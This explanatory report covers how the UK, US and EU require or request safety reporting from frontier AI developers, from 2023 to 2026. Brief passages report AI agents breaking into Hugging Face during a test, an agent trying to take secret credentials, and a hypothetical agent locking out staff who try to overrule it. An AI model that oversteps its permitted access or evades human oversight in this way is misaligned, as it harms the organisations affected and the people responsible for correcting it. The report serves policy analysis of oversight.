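# Mandatory safety reporting by frontier AI developers in the UK, the US and the EU

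## What governments ask frontier AI developers to report

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, writing software and looking for security holes in a network. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model (its weights) until it performs such tasks well. A bank that runs a customer chatbot on another company's model is not a frontier developer. Each law covers a slightly different set of developers.

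Safety reporting means telling a government how a company builds and tests its AI models, what dangers it has found, what safeguards it uses and what has gone wrong. The UK, the US and the EU have all asked frontier AI developers for this information since 2023. The UK has relied on promises from developers and put off legislation. The EU and California now require some reports by law, and New York will do so from January 2027. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the US federal government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the federal government now asks developers to cooperate instead.

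### Why officials cannot see for themselves

Officials have a harder time checking the safety of a frontier model than that of a new car, which they can buy and crash. Nobody, including the developer, can tell everything a model can do by inspecting its weights. People have to test it, and testers tend to find the abilities they thought to look for. Before release, the model is on computers the developer controls, so outsiders need permission to test it. After release, officials can query it as any customer can, but with its safeguards switched on, which gives poor evidence of what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards.

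The company's records of how it tested the model are just as hard for outsiders to get. Suppose a developer announces that its model gave testers no useful help in making a pathogen. The model may lack the knowledge, or the testers may have tried for only an afternoon. An outsider can't tell which without the company's own files.

Developers also use models internally before releasing them, for instance to write code or to attack practice targets in security tests, and things can go wrong at this stage. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test, according to its August technical report on the incident. Hugging Face could see the break-in, but OpenAI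 held the records of the test. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Some of them presumably learned of the activity from these notifications.

Geography adds a further obstacle for the UK. Most of the most advanced models come from firms with headquarters in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach, as MPs pointed out in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). (A country can still attach duties to selling a model within its borders, which is how the EU reaches American companies.)

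*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt and colleagues, 2024) described a growing consensus among specialists that developers should report safety information to trusted people in government and industry. The UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament a reason for this in October 2026, saying that the government cannot rely on the companies alone to assess the risks of what they build (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government still relies on companies to write the reports, but officials get an account that they can question, compare with other companies' accounts and hold the company to later.

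### Four kinds of reporting

The simplest report is a notice that a model exists or that a company is training one. Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, covered companies that were training, or planning to train, a model above a set size. Such a notice helps officials decide where to look but gives them almost no information about the model's dangers.

Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send a Model Report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most capable models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Many developers already publish a similar but less detailed document called a "model card", which describes what a model is for and how it performed in tests. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, favours quite specific reporting requirements because this practice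 is so widespread, governments know roughly which categories of information they want, and regulators can specify them.

An incident report comes after something has gone wrong. California, for example, requires a frontier developer to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A duty that begins only when somebody has suffered harm will miss near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In *Cyber security*, Miller describes a near miss at his own company, HelmGuard, where an AI agent tried to fetch secret credentials from live systems before the company's defences stopped it. This is one company's anecdote, and HelmGuard is a user of agents, not a frontier developer, but it illustrates why near misses interest regulators. They show a weakness while it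 is still easy to fix.

In the remaining kind of reporting, a regulator sends a developer a question and the developer answers or hands over the files. Kolt and colleagues recount that in 2023 the UK government asked several leading AI companies for details of their safety practices and published what it received. Those companies were free to decline, but the EU's AI Office can make similar requests that are legally binding. Officials can ask about matters that no form anticipated, but they have to know enough to ask, and for that they often depend on an earlier notice or incident report.

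Testing is separate from reporting, although governments often discuss them together. When a developer lets the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test a model before release, the institute gathers its own evidence and does not have to rely on the company's account. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with major developers to test their models before release for national security risks, including cyber attacks and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Neither body is a regulator. Testers with access to a model may still not know about an accident during its training, so access does not replace reporting. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the UK's lack of legal powers to obtain models and its lack of mandatory incident reporting as separate gaps.

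### Reporting, publishing and licensing

Developers can disclose information to officials in confidence or to the public, and California uses both methods. A frontier developer there must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, while its incident reports go to the state.

What a company can sensibly report depends on who will read it. A confidential report can explain exactly how testers got past a safeguard, but publishing that explanation would show attackers how to do the same and might reveal trade secrets. But only a public report lets independent researchers and journalists check the company's claims, and they may notice what a small government team misses. Political statements often don't distinguish between the two audiences. For example, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants developers to be open about what they know and to report incidents quickly, so that both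 governments and the public hear about the risks, according to 10 Downing Street's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (December 2026). A law would have to specify which information goes to whom.

Licensing is a much stronger measure. Under a licensing system a company needs permission before it trains or releases a model, and silence from the regulator means no. Under a reporting system the company informs the regulator and carries on. An official who reads an alarming report can stop the release only if some other law provides the power to do so. (The European Commission has such a power under the EU's AI Act. MPs on the UK committee list its absence as another gap, separate from the one on incident reporting.)

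The distinction between reporting and approval shaped the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It calls for a framework under which developers can choose to give the federal government access to certain models for 30 days before release. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the order imposes no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could harm American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The distinction is not always clear, however, because a law that required companies to report 30 days before every release would delay each one by up to a month, even if no official could block a release.

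### Voluntary, mandatory and code-backed duties

A voluntary commitment is a promise to a government that no law enforces. In 2023 several developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and some promised the UK early access to their models. A company that breaks such a promise may lose goodwill, but it commits no offence. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*, Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release. No UK statute required it to. Ministers can put some pressure on companies to keep their promises by threatening to legislate. Narayan has said that Britain could introduce binding rules if the voluntary arrangements stop protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

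A duty is mandatory if a law imposes it, normally with a penalty for ignoring it. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) explains that the June 2026 order binds federal agencies, which had until 1 August to design the framework. Participation remains optional for developers.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed at the start of December 2026, raises the same question. The bill requires essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours. In October, ministers said they might add the reporting of AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the duty might fall only on the victims and not on AI companies, as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises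 greater safeguards*. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment on AI incidents, with the detail to follow in secondary legislation after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Miller reads the resulting clause as letting the government gather information when an incident stems from a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent, while leaving the reporting of near misses voluntary.

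The EU combines a binding law with a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with it. The AI Act imposes duties on every developer of a general-purpose model in the EU market, and heavier ones on developers of the most capable models. The Act states these duties broadly, and the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into concrete steps, including the Model Report. Companies that sign and follow the code can cite it as evidence that they are complying with the Act, while those that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in July 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

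### What training compute measures

Any law aimed at frontier developers needs a way to identify them, and most rely at least partly on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one simple calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. The laws count total operations.) The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, belongs in its most capable class.

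Lawmakers care about capability but use compute as a proxy, because developers can estimate compute before training starts from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. Developers can test capability only once a model exists. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, but the relation is loose because engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model trained with relatively little compute.

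### The main instruments, 2023 to 2026

The UK began with a white paper in March 2023 that set out principles for existing regulators to apply without new legal powers and anticipated a later statutory duty on those regulators (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, 2023). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, which are their written policies for assessing and acting on severe risks.

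American law is the least settled. The bipartisan Frontier Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting from advanced AI developers (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). A separate discussion draft from June would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The table gives the position in December 2026.

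| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Date | Binding on developers? | Status today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI regulation white paper | March 2023 | No | No comprehensive AI law has followed |
| UK | Promises of early access for government testers | 2023 | No | In use, through AISI |
| US (federal) | Commitments to the White House | July 2023 | No | Congress has not made them law |
| US (federal) | Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Yes, for reporting | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
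| International | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | No | Still a promise without legal force |
| EU | AI Act | August 2024 (entry into force) | Yes | Duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| US (federal) | Testing agreements with CAISI | From August 2024 | No | In use |
| EU | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | No, but a way to comply with the AI Act | In use |
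| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | September 2025 | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | December 2025 | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US (federal) | Executive order on AI innovation and security | June 2026 | No | Voluntary framework in place |
| US (federal) | Frontier Act | July 2026 | Would be | Bill in Congress |
| UK | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, AI amendment | October 2026 | Unsettled; detail left to secondary legislation | Bill in Parliament |

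## The UK position: voluntary first, law later

Ministers from both of Britain's main parties have said since early 2024 that the companies building the most powerful AI models will need binding rules at some point. No such rules applied in December 2026. The House of Lords Library, which prepares research for peers, describes the UK as having no AI-specific legislation. Existing laws and a set of principles without legal force cover AI according to how it is used, so a bank's credit model falls under the rules for lending. The government has changed its promise to go further several times, and each version is easy to mistake for a bigger commitment than ministers made.

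### The 2023 white paper

On 29 March 2023, a fortnight after OpenAI released GPT-4, Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, presented a white paper to Parliament. Her department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had produced the paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). A white paper sets out a government's plans and creates no legal duties. Donelan wrote that the government did not intend to introduce new legislation at first, because doing so too early could burden businesses.

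The paper contains five principles for developing and using AI: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and obtain a remedy. Existing regulators would interpret these principles in their own fields, and there would be no new AI regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, would work out what fairness requires of a bank's credit model.

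DSIT chose not to write the principles into law, arguing that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to later advances. It did expect to introduce one new statutory duty when parliamentary time allowed, which would require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. A regulator would have to weigh the principles seriously when making decisions but could still conclude that other considerations mattered more. The government planned to drop the idea if regulators turned out to be applying the principles well without it. The duty would have applied to regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority and would not have required companies training frontier models to give the government any information.

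Donelan justified the focus on uses with the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when summarising a long article than when giving medical advice. This focus is sensible for most AI products, but it leaves a gap in the oversight of frontier developers. A company may discover during training that its model can find and exploit security holes, months before any customer uses it. A regulator that oversees banks or hospitals has no particular reason to ask about the model at that point.

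In the 2023 white paper, DSIT considered foundation models, which are trained on very large amounts of data and which people can adapt to many tasks. It judged it premature to regulate them specifically. It also suggested that the government could monitor large language models (the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) by tracking the compute developers used to train them, and that this might involve statutory reporting for models above a certain size. The government asked for views on whether measuring compute would be useful, but it proposed no size threshold or penalty and did not call for mandatory reporting by developers.

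In the meantime, ministers expected to learn about new risks from a central government team. The team would monitor AI risks across the economy and watch for emerging trends, partly by bringing companies together to talk. It would rely largely on what developers chose to tell it about unreleased models.

### The conditions for binding rules

The government's position on frontier developers had moved by February 2024, when DSIT published its response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). Since the consultation, the government had hosted the first AI Safety Summit, where leading developers promised to share their most powerful models with governments for testing. Ministers still thought voluntary measures were right for the time being, but they now wrote that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, once governments understood the risks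 better.

Ministers also narrowed their case for binding requirements to the small number of organisations that develop "highly capable general-purpose AI". The response defines these organisations as companies investing large resources in designing and building the most capable foundation models. Ministers accepted that these models are a problem for a framework built around particular uses. One model can be used in a hospital, a bank and a school at the same time, and none of the regulators for those places oversees the company that trained it.

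DSIT attached conditions to any new law. The government would consider legislating if:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and ministers had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- ministers were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- the new law would not unduly hold back innovation and competition.

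These conditions leave much to ministers' judgement. None of them includes a date or a number, so no particular event obliges the government to act. Ministers could disagree, for example, about whether the condition on voluntary measures has been met. Anthropic reportedly released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI. One minister could take that as proof that not every company will carry out voluntary measures, and another could call it an isolated lapse by a company that usually cooperates.

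The condition about safeguards is also hard to assess in practice, because developers hold much of the evidence on whether their safeguards are adequate. A government without reporting powers has to rely on companies' cooperation and its own testing to find out whether it needs those powers.

The executive summary describes the purpose of the "binding requirements" as making developers accountable for the safety of their technology. That could mean compulsory reports, but it could equally mean compulsory testing or stricter legal liability. President Biden's order, issued a few months earlier, specifically required reports.

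Donelan noted in her foreword that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all supported the UK's approach, which contained no binding rules for them. They are among the companies that such rules would one day cover. DSIT asked a number of regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024, but the response set no deadline for legislation. Ministers wrote only that they would take their time and legislate when they were confident it was right.

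### Labour's promise and the missing bill

Sunak called an election before his government had settled what the binding rules would be. Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", without the conditions the Conservatives had set. It did not mention reporting.

Labour weakened its promise within two weeks of winning the election. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. This committed it to working out what a law should contain. The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

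Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate the following year to make developers' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. No bill followed. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the legislation in favour of a broader AI bill that would also cover copyright. Technology companies and the creative industries were fighting bitterly over copyright, so a fairly narrow measure for a handful of developers had to wait for the government to resolve a much larger dispute.

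By the summer of 2026 ministers were talking about AI legislation in different terms. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that when peers debated AI regulation on 4 June, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra opened her reply with AI's potential to transform science, public services and productivity, and described secure use as a condition for getting those benefits. Six weeks later, a peer asked directly about AI legislation, and the government pointed to its planned "regulation for growth Bill" and to the work of AISI (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The bill's stated purpose was to make sure that regulation helps the economy grow. The manifesto had promised rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but the minister's opening answer offered nothing specific to them.

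That exchange took place on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. The attack changed the argument in Parliament over the following months. Ministers looked for something they could add to a cyber security bill already going through the Lords, rather than returning to the idea of a bill for frontier developers.

### What ministers offered in October 2026

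On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a package of measures on AI risk. Some were definite: the government would extend two pilot projects that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government computer systems, and AISI was testing the latest generation of models.

The parts about reporting were much more tentative. The government would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services against AI risks, including what it calls loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human oversight. It would "look at" how people could identify and report near misses. It would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". That last phrase suggests officials were thinking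 mainly of the organisations that run hospitals, power networks and similar services. The announcement does not commit the government to making frontier developers file safety reports.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke more forcefully than this on the same day. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers to listen to their own scientists' warnings of danger, to investigate unexpected behaviour, and not to release a system whose risks they cannot control. ITPro reported that he also argued in the speech that if the British state has no meaningful control over the technologies the country depends on, neither do the people it represents. Ignoring his advice would not have broken any law, however. His warning that binding rules could follow resembles the government's position in 2024.

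Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute made much the same point about the announcement. She noted that many of its commitments were to consider something, and told ITPro that it contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". That was accurate on 12 October, but the government partly addressed her criticism a week later by proposing a new power.

The announcement also mentioned AI verification, a young field that develops ways to check a company's claims about how it built and tested a system. The Cabinet Office promised more details in the coming months. Verification could eventually make safety reports more trustworthy, but it does not require developers to write them. It can only check claims that a developer has made, so it would not cover a dangerous ability the developer did not mention.

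### How the AI-agent clause works

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was originally about ordinary cyber security. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, it amends the 2018 regulations on network and information systems to protect services such as electricity, water and the NHS. Those regulations require an organisation that runs an essential service to keep its computer systems secure and to tell its regulator when an incident seriously disrupts the service. The bill extends such duties to more organisations, including data centres.

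Several peers wanted the bill to deal with AI more directly. By the middle of August, Baroness Kidron had proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a "relevant digital service", a category that covers online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) records that she wanted to find out whether the definition already included large language models and chatbots. Peers often propose such amendments to make a minister explain a bill on the record, and then withdraw them. If a chatbot counted as a relevant digital service, its provider could have reporting duties of its own.

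Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, partly in response to the Hugging Face attack, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience because he thought the bill, which covered 12 infrastructure sectors, left out too much of the economy. In early October, the government was resisting a single regulator and had proposed 64 amendments of its own. Responsibility for the bill had moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport because DSIT, which had written the papers of 2023 and 2024, no longer existed.

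The government proposed its amendment on AI agents on 19 October, and the Lords added it to the bill. According to Telecompaper, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and to stop them from happening again. The clause creates a power that ministers can use later. It does not set a reporting form or a deadline, and several further steps are needed before any company has to report to the government.

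Parliament has to pass the bill, and ministers then have to consult industry and write secondary legislation. These are detailed rules that ministers make under a power in an Act, and Parliament can usually accept or reject them but not amend them. Once the rules exist, the government could gather information about an incident only after someone establishes that a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent caused it. The bill was still before Parliament at the beginning of December, so a report under the clause is unlikely before 2027.

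It is less clear who would have to provide the information. Suppose a water company gives an AI agent the job of scheduling its pumps, and the agent locks out the staff who try to overrule it. The water company runs an essential service, so it already has a regulator and duties under the 2018 regulations. Officials could build on those duties fairly easily. But if the fault lay in the model itself, the American company that trained it might hold the most useful evidence, such as records of similar behaviour in testing. The developer does not become an operator of an essential service in Britain just because a British water company uses its model.

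The 2018 regulations already cover some developers, such as Google and Microsoft, because they provide cloud computing. Their duties concern the security and reliability of the cloud service, and would not require them to tell a regulator what they had discovered while training a new model. A developer with no cloud business would not have even these duties. The bill therefore binds operators of essential services more clearly than it binds frontier developers, whatever ministers decide to do with the new power.

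Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. In her view, it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with wide discretion to inspect them and test their products. If she is right, ministers could write rules that reach the American developer in the example above. Miller describes a narrower power to gather information after a particular kind of incident. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Smith is describing the most that ministers could do with the power and Miller is describing when they could use it. I would put more weight on what the eventual rules require than on either account, since officials learn nothing about developers from a power that ministers never use against them.

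The wording leaves other questions open. Miller objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. Many businesses do not monitor their agents at all, so the least careful companies could use this argument to escape the clause if their agents caused damage. It is also unclear how the clause would treat an agent that follows its instructions exactly. An agent told to free up storage might delete a hospital's backups while staff watched the logs without understanding them, and it is not obvious that anyone's oversight would have failed in the ordinary sense.

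When MPs debated the bill in late November, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident that the clause would cover. According to Miller, he replied that he might have to write to her. A company would need an example to know whether it had something to report, and the government had been working on the clause for at least a month. Still, ministers are sometimes caught without an answer, so the exchange does not prove that the clause covers nothing.

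If Miller is right that near-miss reporting stays voluntary, the clause leaves out one of the measures ministers said on 12 October they were considering. They could return to it in secondary legislation if the final wording of the power allows.

### What the parliamentary committees wanted

Two committees called for more than the government was offering. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes MPs and peers, recommended a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It was concerned with all the ways AI can harm people's rights, a much wider subject than the safety of frontier models. A single regulator would still matter for safety reporting, because developers would have an obvious body to report to. At present, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can tell AISI, which has no regulatory powers, or try to work out which sector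 regulator might be responsible.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused more closely on frontier models in its November report, *Guardrails for growth*. The AI-agent clause partly addresses one of the gaps in UK law that the report listed, the one on incident reporting. It covers only incidents that involve agents and fall within rules that have not yet been written. As Miller and Telecompaper describe it, the clause is about learning from cyber incidents, so it would not let officials block a model's release. Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a reply would be expected in January 2027.

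Around the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister. He told it that he wants developers to be open, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This is closer to safety reporting by frontier developers than anything in the October announcement.

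Burnham, however, is seeking it through an international agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI that he plans to negotiate during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Such an agreement could reach developers based abroad, but it would take time, and other governments would have to agree to it. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that Britain doesn't need to wait for anyone's permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The government has not published a bill to impose such a condition.

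## What the voluntary arrangements have delivered

Frontier AI developers have kept many of the promises they have made to governments since 2023. Most of the large ones publish safety frameworks and model cards, and several let AISI test their models before release. They disclose much less about other subjects, such as how they protect model weights from theft. AISI's access turned out to depend on the US government as well as the companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, and ministers spent several weeks getting access back.

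### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to protect model weights and to label AI-generated images and sound.

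Two of the commitments were to share information. Companies would tell governments and each other what they learned about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards. They would also publish a report on each significant new model, describing its capabilities, limitations and safety test results, though they could leave out results that were too dangerous to publish.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept the commitments. At first the commitments covered only models more powerful than the best already on the market, so they did not apply to a new model that was less powerful than GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

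The UK published its own account of good practice on 27 October 2023, a few days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a DSIT paper, describes nine practices that developers could adopt, including "model reporting and information sharing". DSIT said this practice would let governments see what developers were building and help customers make better choices about which systems to use.

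The paper separates information about a company's general procedures, such as how it assesses risk, from information about a particular model. It also suggests giving governments a fuller account than the public. This resembles the design of a reporting law, but the paper sets no deadlines or penalties, and no company had to follow it.

At the Bletchley summit on 2 November, a group of governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The agreement, set out in a statement by the summit's chair, did not specify how long government testers would have with a model or whether the developer had to wait for their results. Rishi Sunak presented it as a way to stop companies "marking their own homework".

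Sixteen companies made more detailed promises in Seoul in May 2024 by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain what it would do as a model approached that level. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release the model at all.

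The Seoul signatories also agreed to tell the public how they were carrying out these promises, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were still supposed to share more detailed information with trusted bodies, including their home governments. Most of the leading developers are American, so the commitments gave the UK no particular claim to the confidential details.

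AISI's access to models depends on separate arrangements with individual developers. The UK government has published memoranda of understanding with some of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, but these describe cooperation in general terms and have no legal force. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, the institute's researchers remove many of the restrictions in the public version of a model and set it difficult tasks. They then pass their findings to the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards before release. The public sees the results only if AISI or the developer publishes them.

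### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues checked all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. A company scored one point on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator, and zero if they did not. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

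The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, took the top six places. Membership may have encouraged them to disclose more, but governments and journalists also watch these companies most closely.

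The results vary a great deal between indicators, including those on sharing information.

| What the indicator required | Companies with public evidence (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report a model's capabilities | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which a model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Join a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
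| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Every company described what its models could do, which it has commercial reasons to do. OpenAI scored highest but lost points for not reporting its model's limitations or the uses it was suitable for. Readers need that information more than a list of capabilities to judge whether a model is safe.

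Sharing information with governments is the item in the study closest to safety reporting, and only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for it. Both had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) test their models. The other 14 companies may have told officials a good deal in private. The White House commitments required companies to publish information about their models, but not proof that they had kept their other promises. The study therefore measures what outsiders can verify, which is probably less than the companies did.

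The same caution applies to the lowest-scoring commitment, on protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it describes.) A developer has good reasons not to publish its security arrangements in full. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible without helping thieves.

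Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but this average is inflated because many of them scored full marks for making no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

These scores don't measure how much the commitments changed what companies do, because a company that would have published a model card anyway earns the same point as one that started doing so because of the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they have done to keep it and whether they have changed anything. They also want commitments to specify what would count as keeping them, since some of the White House text is too vague to judge. For example, one commitment asks companies to "advance" privacy, which almost any company could claim to have done.

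The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published frameworks. The count doesn't show whether companies follow their frameworks, which outsiders can rarely observe.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

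Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, showed how hard it is to settle whether a company has broken a voluntary promise. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and called it "experimental". About three weeks later it published a model card, which critics said contained little about safety testing. A longer version followed at the end of April.

In August 2025 sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They argued that releasing the model without details of its safety testing set a dangerous precedent. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by AISI. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and Baroness Kidron,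 who a year later proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

Both sides could find support in the Seoul text. It provides for public transparency but sets no date for publishing information about an individual model, so Google could argue that publishing a model card three weeks after an experimental release was good enough. The parliamentarians could answer that safety information is most useful before people start using a model, and that calling a release experimental makes little difference to someone who can already use it. I find the parliamentarians' argument more persuasive as a matter of good practice, but weaker as a reading of what Google had promised. The dispute ended without a ruling because no court or regulator could decide it.

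Transparency did not improve across the industry in 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was about 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, compared with 58 in 2024. The 2025 edition used tougher criteria and added some companies, so the lower average does not mean that every company had become more secretive. The range of scores is more informative than the fall, with IBM at 95 and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney at 14 each. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can be as open as IBM or tell the public very little.

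### How AISI got access

Government testing started slowly after Bletchley. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers were pressing the UK for more detail about its tests, including how long they would take and what would happen if they revealed a risk. In April Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had still not let AISI test new models before release. Google DeepMind had come closest to doing so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a good idea but very hard to do.

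Some of the delay had practical causes. AISI had existed for less than six months, and the Bletchley statement had left the terms of testing for later. But a company also had little reason to hurry, because it could release its model on schedule whether or not AISI had seen it.

The institute published its first results in May 2024, on five models already available to the public. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, it found that none could complete long, complicated tasks without supervision and that all were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The institute then had just over 30 staff in London and was about to open an office in San Francisco, close to the developers whose models it wanted to test.

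Access improved soon afterwards. Anthropic gave AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. Later that year, the British and American governments jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before their release. No new law had prompted this, so the early reports of companies refusing access are poor evidence that voluntary testing cannot work.

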